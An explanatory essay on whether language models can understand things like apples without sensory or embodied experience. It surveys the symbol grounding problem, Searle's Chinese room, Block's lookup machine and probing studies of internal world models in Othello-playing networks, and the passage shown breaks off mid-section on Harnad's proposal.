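# Whether AI systems can understand the world without embodied experience

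## The apple argument and what it assumes

Philosophers have long argued over whether a mind could understand the world without ever having sensed it. The question now applies to existing machines: language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. When asked about apples, a language model will describe them as sweet, red and smooth. But it has never tasted an apple, and if it learned from text alone, it has never seen or felt one either. In *The Explanatory Gap of AI*, the blogger dmvaldman asks of such a system, "in what way, if any, can we say it understands apples?"

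Many people answer that it does not understand them at all. Call their reasoning the apple argument:

1. Understanding apples requires experience of apples.
2. A system trained on data has had no experience of apples.
3. So the system recognises patterns in its data and does not understand apples.
4. Other concepts rest on experience in the same way, so the system's understanding is limited generally.

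The argument has many versions and no founding paper. The closest idea in the academic literature is the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990, about how symbols inside a system can mean something by themselves and not only to the people who read them. The computer scientist Kennington (2026) endorses the apple argument in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, saying that people know how apples look, feel and taste, and so "apples don't mean much to models". Kennington's first question to ChatGPT was whether it had ever seen an apple, and it replied that it had never seen anything. The reply is weak evidence, since a chatbot's descriptions of itself also come from its training, but premise 2 needs little support when a model has learned only from text. Francesca Carota goes further in *Do we understand a word by the company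 it keeps?*, a post on the Max Planck Institute blog MPI TalkLing. Carota traces the meaning of "apple" to seeing, touching and biting into apples, and concludes that making sense of words is uniquely human. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) state the argument in order to reject it in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. In their version, the model has never tasted, touched or smelled an apple and cannot sort apples from oranges.

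Step 3 claims that the system does not understand and that it matches patterns instead. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes both claims. It argues that nothing in a language model's workings corresponds to the relation of experience between a human and the world, so the model is left with "sophisticated pattern matching". To judge whether pattern matching rules out understanding, we need to know what understanding is, and it helps to know what the patterns are.

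### How the systems learn

Training starts from a very large body of text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In an example from a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, "beautiful" stays whole while the name of the Dutch city Leiden becomes "Lei" and "den". The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text reads "The apple tasted sweet". After "The apple tasted", an untrained model spreads its probabilities over the whole vocabulary more or less at random. The training procedure compares this output with the word that in fact follows, and adjusts the numbers inside the network slightly, so that "sweet" would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the answers. In symbols,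 the model learns to estimate the probability of a whole text as a product:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Developers usually tune the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

The model represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Kennington uses a small textbook example to show how text can produce these numbers. The example uses eight common words: arts, boil, data, function, large, sugar, summarized, water. Each gets a 1 if it appears near "apricot" and a 0 if it does not, so "apricot" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1). "Pineapple" gets the same list, while "digital" gets (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two fruits are grouped together, far from "digital", even though no one has told the computer what a fruit is. Later methods learned the numbers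 by predicting words from their neighbours instead of counting; word2vec, introduced in 2013, usually needed only 100 to 500 numbers per word. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, also computes a new vector for each word from the words around it, so the apple in a recipe and the Apple in a stock report get different vectors.

Proponents of the apple argument have these patterns in mind. The process uses a great deal of writing by people who have eaten apples, but no actual apples.

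A multimodal model takes in other kinds of data besides text. In the usual design for images, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, one network turns a picture into vectors, and a small connecting network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model already uses for words. The language model then processes the words and picture together. This requires the vectors for a picture and its description to match. OpenAI trained CLIP (2021) on captioned images, moving the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so that the vector for a photograph of an apple ends up close to the vector for the phrase "a photograph of an apple".

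Robot controllers add movement. Google made RT-2 (2023) by further training an image-and-text model on records of robots at work. These records represent each movement as text tokens, so the model's output can steer a robot arm. A similar system, π0 (2024), can fold laundry. Such a controller receives camera images of the results of its last movement, and a text-only model's training includes nothing equivalent. However, most of these controllers still learn from recorded demonstrations, much as a language model learns from recorded text.

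### What is left of the second premise

Premise 2 was a safe claim about GPT-3, which appeared in 2020 and had learned only from text. It now needs revising, because most frontier models take in images, as van Duijn and colleagues report, and the leading ones also process sound. They can tell an apple from an orange in a photograph, which Mandelkern and Linzen listed among the things a model with language alone could not do. A more accurate premise would be that these systems have processed pictures of apples, and perhaps recordings of people biting into them, but have never tasted, smelled or handled one.

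Proponents tend to think this concession barely weakens their argument. Kennington calls image-and-text models a step in the right direction, but adds that images are only a small part of the physical experience from which people draw meaning. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), multimodal training does not close the gap between symbols and the world in any system documented up to early 2026. The philosopher John Searle, as dmvaldman recounts, argued more radically that a computer given a camera and arms would only receive more symbols.

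In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2024) raises a puzzle for every view discussed here. Image and text files both reach the model as strings of binary numbers, and the model processes them in much the same way, so it is unclear why one should give it concepts that the other cannot. Someone who shares Searle's view will say that neither does. Chalmers tentatively leans towards the view that a text-only model may already be doing something like sensing if it handles written-out image data well enough.

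### What "experience" and "limited" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "experience" in premise 1 can stand for quite different things.

It can mean sensory contact, which is receiving signals caused by the things themselves. A camera pointed at an apple is enough for that. A photograph in the training data arguably counts too, though indirectly, since light from the apple produced it.

It can also mean embodiment, having a body that acts in the world and feels the results. *It takes a body to understand the world*, a 2023 article in The Conversation about GPT-3, ties the meaning of words to people's abilities to act, perceive and have emotions, and points out that the model doesn't use its predictions to get anything done in the world. Stronger versions of this view require the body to be alive and have needs. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*,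 argue that requiring a body is too strict. They define grounding as tying symbols, consistently and causally, to things outside the symbols, and embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. They argue that an agent that lived entirely on the internet, pursued goals there and learned from the results could be grounded and intelligent without being embodied. However, their subject is intelligence in general, and they allow that physical intuition may need a body, which is a large exception when the question is about understanding apples.

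"Experience" can also mean felt experience, such as what it is like for someone to taste an apple, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Masi (2025) takes this reading in *No Consciousness?* and holds that there is no meaning without consciousness. Masley (2026) disagrees in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, arguing that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they need information that many parts of a system can use at once. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If Seth and Masi are both right, meaning requires felt experience, which in turn requires a living body, so camera footage will not help an AI system understand.

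One of these can occur without the others. A webcam has contact with the apple in front of it but moves nothing and, nearly everyone supposes, feels nothing. Someone dreaming of an apple has the felt experience with no apple in the room. The argument works only if "experience" keeps one meaning throughout. The meaning changes if someone defends premise 1 by recalling the taste of an apple, which is felt experience, and then defends premise 2 by noting that the model has no tongue, which is a lack of sensory contact. Adding a chemical sensor would provide that contact but would not settle whether the model feels taste.

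"Limited" can also cover a wide range of claims. dmvaldman quotes Searle's verdict that a computer's understanding is not partial or incomplete but "zero". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a dispute among cognitive scientists over weaker claims. Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts, while Goddu and colleagues reply that the models "don't know anything" in the human sense. The cognitive scientist Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, writes that if humanlike understanding depends on embodiment, then models trained on text alone cannot understand language, "at least in the same way that humans do". That final qualification turns a denial of any understanding into a claim compatible with the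 models understanding a good deal.

The most modest claim is that a system without experience does worse at some tasks. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models on 1,400 questions about the five senses and found that even the best fell short. In *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, the columnist Thorbecke (2026) reports the robotics executive Junghee Ryu's view that language models plan well but cannot do any job that needs dexterity.

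Each pairing of a kind of experience with a degree of limitation gives a different thesis about apples:

| What the system lacks | No understanding | Partial understanding | Weaker performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory contact | With no signals from apples, "apple" means nothing to it | It knows that apples are fruit but only half grasps "red" and "sweet" | It makes mistakes about how apples look, smell and taste |
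| Embodiment | Whatever cannot pick, eat or need an apple has no idea of one | It lacks a full grasp of "bite" and "peel" | It cannot peel an apple, or misjudges what will happen to a dropped one |
| Felt experience | Without consciousness there is no meaning of any kind | It misses what the taste is like and may have the rest | Some task defeats it because it has never felt anything |

Evidence for one of these theses often does not support the neighbouring ones. A robot that drops the apple has shown poor dexterity, but so has a toddler who drops it and knows what an apple is. No test score could refute the claim that meaning requires consciousness, because its defenders already grant that an unconscious system might answer every question correctly. Experiments can most directly settle the claims in the right-hand column. The claim in the bottom row of that column has the fewest supporters.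 Chalmers, for example, doubts that sensory experience as such necessarily improves performance on cognitive tasks.

### From apples to everything else

Step 4 also assumes that what holds for "apple" holds for concepts in general. Kennington supports this assumption by describing how children learn words, which range from the concrete ("ball", "red") to the abstract ("democracy", "utopia"). Children learn concrete words first, by interacting with the things themselves, and those words then help them learn the others. If concepts depend on each other in this way, a poor grasp of concrete concepts would also weaken a model's grasp of abstract ones. But Kennington also says that people often define abstract words by other words, and language models are good at learning relations between words. A lack of embodied experience might therefore badly impair a model's understanding of "sweet" but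 only slightly impair its understanding of "democracy".

Step 4 assumes a form of empiricism, the view that concepts come from the senses. Chalmers collects some classic statements of this view. Aristotle wrote that "the soul never thinks without an image", Aquinas that the intellect contains nothing that was not previously in the senses, and Hume that all our simple ideas derive at first from simple impressions. Locke gave an example similar to the apple in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689): someone who has never tasted a pineapple has no idea of that particular flavour. Rationalists denied that thought depends on the senses. Plato held that we can think about the forms, the abstract originals of things, before we have senses or a body, and Descartes that the pure intellect works independently of the senses. Aristotle and Aquinas were closer to the rationalists than this suggests,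 because they meant their claim to cover only humans and accepted that angels and God think without any capacity to sense. The apple argument needs the claim to hold for every possible thinker, since language models are not human.

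## What understanding is, and how it differs from pattern recognition

The apple argument works only if a lack of experience implies a lack of understanding, and that depends on what understanding is. Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand a thing is to see how its parts fit together. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) start there too in *Machine understanding*, a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, but they observe that theories of understanding soon diverge.

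Three accounts of understanding differ on what it takes to understand apples. On the ability account, it means being able to answer questions about apples, draw inferences about them, explain them and act well with them, in new cases as well as familiar ones. On the model account, it means having an internal representation of how an apple's parts, properties and causes fit together, and using it. On the felt-grasp account, neither is enough, because something understands apples only if they mean something to it, and they can mean something only to a subject with felt experience.

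### Ability, and a machine that looks everything up

We usually judge other people's understanding by what they can do. A child who says "apple" on seeing one may have learned only a label. If the child can also say what will happen to an apple left in the fruit bowl for two months, we credit the child with understanding more than the label. Chen and colleagues find precedents for the ability account in Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, and in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. They also cite the philosopher James Woodward, who interprets "seeing" connections as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

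By this standard, a text-only model understands a lot about apples. It can explain why a cut apple turns brown and what would change if you rubbed the cut side with lemon juice. It can't pick an apple or notice that one has gone soft. So its understanding is partial, and tests can measure how much it understands.

The best-known objection is a hypothetical machine described by the philosopher Block (1981) in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Because English has a finite number of words, the number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is also finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists the ones in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and the machine stores this list on tape. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence,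 B. The judge answers with C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

If the judge asks how a Granny Smith differs from a Golden Delicious, the machine replies that the Granny Smith is sharper and makes a better pie, and it handles any follow-up question just as well. According to the ability account, it understands apples. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the replies and the machine only looks them up. Adding a body wouldn't change this, since sense organs could deliver their signals in small fixed steps, as a digital camera does, without affecting behaviour. A long enough table could then specify what a robot does with an apple in every situation. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends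 partly on the process that produces it.

Block calculates that if 10¹⁵ of an estimated 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine's table needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine, because his opponents make a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely conceivable machine can refute such a claim.

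No language model can work like Block's machine, because its table of replies would not fit in the universe. Anything that answers well across a very wide range of new questions must be doing something other than retrieving whole replies. So although Block's example counts against the view that understanding consists in ability, it gives us little reason to stop treating ability as evidence of understanding. His argument excludes only one kind of process, and it doesn't require a machine to think as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but have a quite different psychology, and he calls it "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

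*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's lack of intelligence shows in the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes. If so, a more careful description of the ability can save the ability account.

### An internal model

Chen and colleagues show what a test score can miss by comparing two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right on a test where LOOK-UP gets 83%. If understanding is equated with the score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On the model account, EQUATION understands them better because it represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP contains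 only a list of times and distances.

If both programs receive a time that is missing from the table, LOOK-UP fails but EQUATION still works. An ability account that counts new cases therefore agrees with the model account here. The two accounts disagree only in a case like Block's, where the table has no gaps.

On the model account, understanding apples requires something inside the system that mirrors how real apples work. Apples become sweeter and softer as they ripen, and a knock damages the flesh, which then turns brown. A system that represented these connections could work out what would happen to an apple in circumstances that no text describes. To understand apples, it would also have to use this representation. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands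 the law. Similarly, a language model whose vectors encode the fact that apples float has not understood that fact if it answers that they sink.

The model account does not address experience, so it leaves open whether a system could build its model of apples from text, from photographs, or only by handling and eating them. Its main difficulty is that nobody has settled which internal properties count, and that the methods for detecting them can be unreliable, as Chen and colleagues warn.

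### Felt grasp

People who find all this beside the point usually hold that a machine could have every ability and every internal model and still understand nothing. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. To understand a word or a thing is to grasp what it means.
2. Things have meaning only for a subject with felt experience.
3. A language model has no felt experience.
4. So a language model understands nothing, apples included.

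The intuition that correct answers aren't enough for understanding usually comes from Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Premise 2 adds a claim about what else understanding requires. It is close to phenomenal intentionality, the view that what it is like to have a thought is ultimately what makes the thought about something.

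Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, defends the premise at length. He points to the familiar drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. What we see changes while the ink stays the same, so Masi infers that the meaning comes from the viewer's mind. He also argues that even our grasp of physics comes from sensation, since we think of mass through the feeling of resistance and of temperature through warmth and cold. In his view, a memory cell labeled "apple" is only a physical state of a circuit, and no description can convey the taste of an apple to someone who has never had one. Like Searle, Masi thinks that a camera or a robot arm would only give the machine more symbols.

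These arguments support something weaker than premise 2. The drawing shows that ink doesn't determine how it is interpreted, but not that whatever interprets it must feel anything. The apple example shows at most that a person who has never tasted an apple doesn't know its taste. According to premise 2, there is no meaning of any kind without experience, not even in the fact that apples grow on trees. Masi also cites many reasoning failures by language models, mostly from reports between 2023 and 2025 on models that newer ones have since replaced. He grants that these failures don't prove that the models lack consciousness or meaning.

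There is also evidence that people process meaning unconsciously. Masi describes experiments in which people respond to the meaning of a masked stimulus while reporting no awareness of it. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex can often identify objects that they say they can't see. According to Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, the computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that if people can understand language unconsciously, consciousness isn't necessary for understanding it. Masi answers that these people may be conscious in a way that they can't report or remember. That may be true, but if experience can be present without being reported or remembered, someone could say the same of a language model, which makes premise 3 harder to defend.

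Premise 3 still has considerable support. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argue from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. On this view, a chatbot's fluent talk is not enough to show that it has an inner life. The argument doesn't bear on premise 2, since one can hold that language models understand but feel nothing.

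Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) take that position in *Understanding without Consciousness*. They distinguish structural meaning from phenomenal access to meaning. Structural meaning is the organisation of concepts through relations that support inference and shift with context. Phenomenal access is a conscious subject's experience of that meaning. They argue that Penrose and Searle mistake the experience for the meaning itself. In their main example, from mathematics, Évariste Galois's definition of a group entailed many properties and relations that no one had yet thought of. That structure existed before anyone experienced it. They give a similar example from programming, where engineers write the first compiler for a new language in an older one, use it to produce a compiler in the new language, and can then discard the first. The new language's rules no longer depend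 on the compiler that first implemented them. Likewise, human experience might have been necessary to create the meanings in our texts without being necessary to work with them.

They agree with Searle about the original Chinese room, whose rulebook contains no internal model of what the sentences mean. They think language models differ because they learn a web of relations among concepts and respond to it in new contexts. They say that seeing red enriches a conscious person's grasp of "red" but adds no new semantic structure.

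The example of groups shows that a structure can exist before anyone experiences it, but a textbook can also contain a structure without understanding it. The reply therefore needs the further claim that responding to the structure in the right way amounts to understanding it. That claim combines the ability account with the model account, and Masi would reject both. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi admit that one could reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings, but they recommend against it because it confuses what someone grasps with how it feels to grasp it. They also argue that meaning has the mathematical form of quantum theory, since the word frequencies of human and machine texts follow a distribution from quantum physics. This argument adds little because, as they acknowledge, a program that pasted old texts together would produce the same frequencies. They say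 that their main argument stands without this one.

A consideration from Chen and colleagues seems to me more damaging to the felt-grasp account.

People often feel that they understand something and turn out to be wrong, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether they do. Another view gives experience a more modest role, as a cause of understanding but not a part of it. Perhaps the only way to build an adequate internal model of love is to have been in love, but the understanding would still consist in the model. If tasting apples plays the same role, then the account of understanding as a felt grasp is replaced by a testable claim about how systems can acquire certain representations.

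### What "mere pattern recognition" could mean

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues coined the most famous phrase for the dismissive view of language models, "stochastic parrot". As Havlík explains it, a stochastic parrot assembles words into sentences according to learned probabilities, and the human reader supplies the meaning.

Understanding involves recognising patterns. A person who knows an apple when she sees one has recognised a pattern, and so has a botanist who places the apple tree in the rose family. Newton's law of gravitation also describes a pattern. The contrast between pattern recognition and understanding makes more sense as one between kinds of pattern. A system might store surface regularities, such as the fact that "apple" often occurs near "crisp" and "pie", or it might represent the process that produces those regularities.

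Havlík gives an example of how little the first kind can involve. A program receives the request "red circle on the sea" and has three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds to choose from. It compares the words with its labels and picks the right combination out of 27. Nobody would say that it understands redness or the sea. Language models differ from this program because they have no fixed menu of answers, and they don't simply repeat their training texts. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi reject the parrot comparison because a model doesn't store all those texts, and forms an internal representation that lets it respond to new questions. But a system can produce new sentences from either a poor representation or a good one, so researchers have to look inside the system to find out which it has.

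### The Othello experiment

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used a board game to show that prediction can lead a network to form an internal model. The experiment dates from 2022 and 2023, and its network was tiny by current standards, but it remains the clearest illustration of how this can happen.

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. One player places black discs and the other white, and every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own. Trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know where the black and white discs are.

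Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of moves, such as C5 or E3, and treated each square as a word. They trained a small network of the same type as a language model to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received no board, rules or disc colours, or even the information that C4 lies next to B4. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To check that the network had not just memorised games, they trained another without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The second network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

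To look for the board inside the network, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate program that takes the network's internal vectors as input and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. A very simple probe was wrong about more than 20% of the squares, but a slightly more complex one was wrong about only 1.7% when it used the best layer of the network. The more complex kind was wrong about 26% or so on an untrained network, so the information came largely from what the network had learned.

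A probe can find information that the network never uses, however. So Li and colleagues changed the information to see what would happen. Suppose the probe reads square E6 as white. They adjusted the network's vectors step by step until the probe read E6 as black, using the rule

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the internal vector, L measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and the desired board, and α sets the step size. Each step moves the vector in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest. The researchers then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both wrong and missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For positions that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in the network's training data, the adjustment reduced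 the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simple probe works if it is used to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. This makes it less likely that the more complex probe had been computing the board state itself. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models and found that they learned similar features of the board.

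On the model account, the network has some understanding of Othello positions, acquired without sensory contact with a board. It is less clear how far this applies to apples. A list of moves contains everything there is to know about the position on the board, but texts about apples leave out a lot, including much of what every reader already knows from eating them.

### Good predictions from a bad map

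Vafa and colleagues obtained a very different result with the streets of Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The networks learned to plan routes well, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by their predictions, it looked little like the real one. Chen and colleagues note that it contained impossible street configurations. A driver with such a map would probably do well on ordinary days and struggle when a road closes.

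The same thing can happen in physics. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would arrive at anything like Newton's explanation. They reasoned that a network's assumptions about the world show in how it extrapolates from a little new information, so they gave a trained network a small amount of data about forces and examined its predictions for other cases. The network predicted orbits very well, but the formula that best fitted its force predictions was nonsensical. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Newton's forces did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data. That paper looks for the reason in a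 network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others.

These results undermine a common argument in defence of language models, that accurate prediction implies a correct internal model. Prediction can still produce one, as the Othello work shows. All of these networks were small by current standards and learned from a single narrow kind of data, so neither side can simply apply the findings to a frontier model's grasp of fruit. In the 2025 study, networks whose extrapolations better matched the true world model also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on it. This suggests that a flawed internal model may go unnoticed on familiar tasks but tends to hurt performance on new ones.

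### Signs of understanding in language models

Researchers have since looked for internal models in networks that learned from ordinary text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses this evidence. It cites one study which found that language models represent sentiment, such as whether a review is positive or negative, along a single direction in their vector space. Another found that models add numbers with the help of wave-like components called Fourier features. This is closer to EQUATION than to LOOK-UP, because the model computes the sum rather than just retrieving it. The paper also cites a sceptical suggestion that a network may be no more than a bag of heuristics, a large collection of rules of thumb that happen to work together.

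Even Masi accepts part of this picture. He grants that language models develop internal structures that work like key aspects of human understanding, and that one could call this a kind of understanding, but he denies that it is the human kind. His position is much milder than the claim that they understand nothing.

Chen and colleagues recommend replacing the general question of whether AI understands with narrower ones of the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a particular system and T a particular subject. A model might have an accurate representation of how apples ripen but a muddled one of how they feel in the hand. The question of whether it understands apples would then have no single answer. The same may be true of a grocer who knows everything about apple varieties but nothing about grafting.

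### Which account each side needs

A proponent of the apple argument needs the felt-grasp account to conclude that no system trained on data understands apples, however well it performs and whatever goes on inside it. The ability and model accounts leave the question open to investigation, and some findings already favour the machines. But if meaning requires consciousness, as the felt-grasp account holds, whether a system has ever encountered an apple makes no difference. The argument then rests on the system's lack of consciousness rather than its lack of contact with apples, since an unconscious robot that bit into one every day would still understand nothing.

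Proponents who care about sensory contact need to add a requirement to the ability or model account. Chen and colleagues describe one such requirement, that the system's abilities or representations must have the right causal history. In their example, an image classifier sorts a picture into "class 949", and this label is connected to strawberries because people trained the system on photographs of strawberries. Under this requirement, a system with no suitable connection to apples could not understand apples in particular, even if it had a perfect internal model of something just like them. The dispute is then over whether writing by people who have eaten apples provides a suitable connection.

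People who think embodiment matters can make an adequate case using the ability account of understanding. Peeling, picking and biting are abilities, and a system without a body lacks them. This supports the conclusion that the system's understanding is partial, but gives no reason to think it understands nothing.

Defenders of language models can't rely on fluent answers alone, because Block's machine would give those too. The model account avoids that objection, but it requires them to show that a model's representation of apples is accurate and that the model uses it. The taxi networks suggest that a model may fail this test even when its answers are good. The account also doesn't guarantee that text is enough for every part of the subject. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person who has both read about strawberries and tasted them may understand them more deeply than someone who has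 only read about them. A defender of language models can accept this and still claim that someone who has only read about strawberries understands them too.

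## The symbol grounding problem

A person who has only read about strawberries has usually seen other fruit and tasted other sweet things, which helps her understand what she reads. A text-only model has no such experiences to draw on. The symbol grounding problem, which Harnad described in 1990, concerns systems like this. It grew out of a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980.

### The Chinese room

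In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but Schank's programs could answer such questions using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle called this position strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

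Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and sits locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and nobody outside could tell from the answers which language he knows. But he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. A computer following the same rules does only what he does with the Chinese symbols, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

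He later put the argument in a more general form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a version from 2010, which comes to this:

1. Programs are purely syntactic: they consist of rules for handling symbols by their shapes.
2. Minds have meanings: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax alone is not enough to produce meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

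The room supports premise 3, because the man has all the syntax but doesn't know what any of it means. Searle had the programs of the 1970s in mind, but the same point applies to language models, since a person with enough time and paper could do a model's arithmetic by hand without knowing what any of the numbers stood for. The conclusion allows for thinking machines, and Searle says that our brains are such machines. He denies only that running the right program is enough for understanding.

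### Is anyone else in the room?

One objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't know which squiggle means "hamburger". Searle also rejects the suggestion that a Chinese-speaking subsystem has formed inside the man. He argues that the English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that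 stomachs understand things.

This answer assumes that if anything inside the man understood Chinese, the man would too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, David Cole and Ned Block think the man who has memorised the program might be more like a case of multiple personality. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, or what it had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle or draw on his memories or beliefs. So if anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, and we can't tell from his incomprehension whether anyone does. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered this version of the objection, but the physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that some disembodied understanding could accompany the man's calculations without affecting his consciousness.

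The exchange leaves a gap in Searle's argument. He can testify that he doesn't understand Chinese, but he needs the stronger claim that nothing in the room does. His critics haven't shown that something does, and he rightly complains that they assume whatever passes the test must understand. Someone who holds the model account of understanding would want to know whether anything in the rulebook mirrors how restaurants work.

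Other critics concede that a computer shut in a room can't understand Chinese, and propose to give it a body. In this "robot reply", the computer controls a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so it can see hamburgers and pick them up. The apple argument relies on a similar idea. Searle first points out that these critics have conceded his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough. Then he imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he returns drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to match but understands no more than before.

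The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between the robot and the world. It doesn't follow that every link would fail, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right link was. Around the same time, many philosophers came to think that the meaning of a word depends partly on causal connections to the things it is about, which made some version of the robot reply attractive. Searle resisted this view and continued to connect meaning with consciousness.

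### A dictionary in an unknown language

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) agrees with Searle about the Chinese room but thinks scientists could learn to supply the missing meaning. He defines a symbol system as one in which explicit rules combine and rearrange tokens according to their shapes, which are arbitrary. The word "apple", for example, doesn't look like an apple. People can interpret such a system as being about the world, just as they can interpret a book, but the meaning then comes from the people interpreting it. Harnad asks how meaning could belong to the system itself.

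Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. We look up a string of characters, find more characters, and look those up too, without ever finding out what anything means. This would be very hard for an adult who already speaks another language, but perhaps not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a language they know and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and that a purely symbolic mind is in this situation. He adds in a footnote that the learner would be no better off with the whole of Chinese literature, a situation that resembles how text-only models learn.

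Harnad thinks that proposals to ground symbols by simply connecting them to a camera badly underestimate the difficulty. Picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of what a mind has to do, so a theory can't leave it to a plug-in device.

### Building "zebra" from the ground up

His own proposal starts from the senses. When a horse comes into view, it casts a shape on the retina, and the system forms an internal copy of that shape, called an iconic representation. By comparing these copies, the system can judge how alike two horses look without knowing what a horse is.

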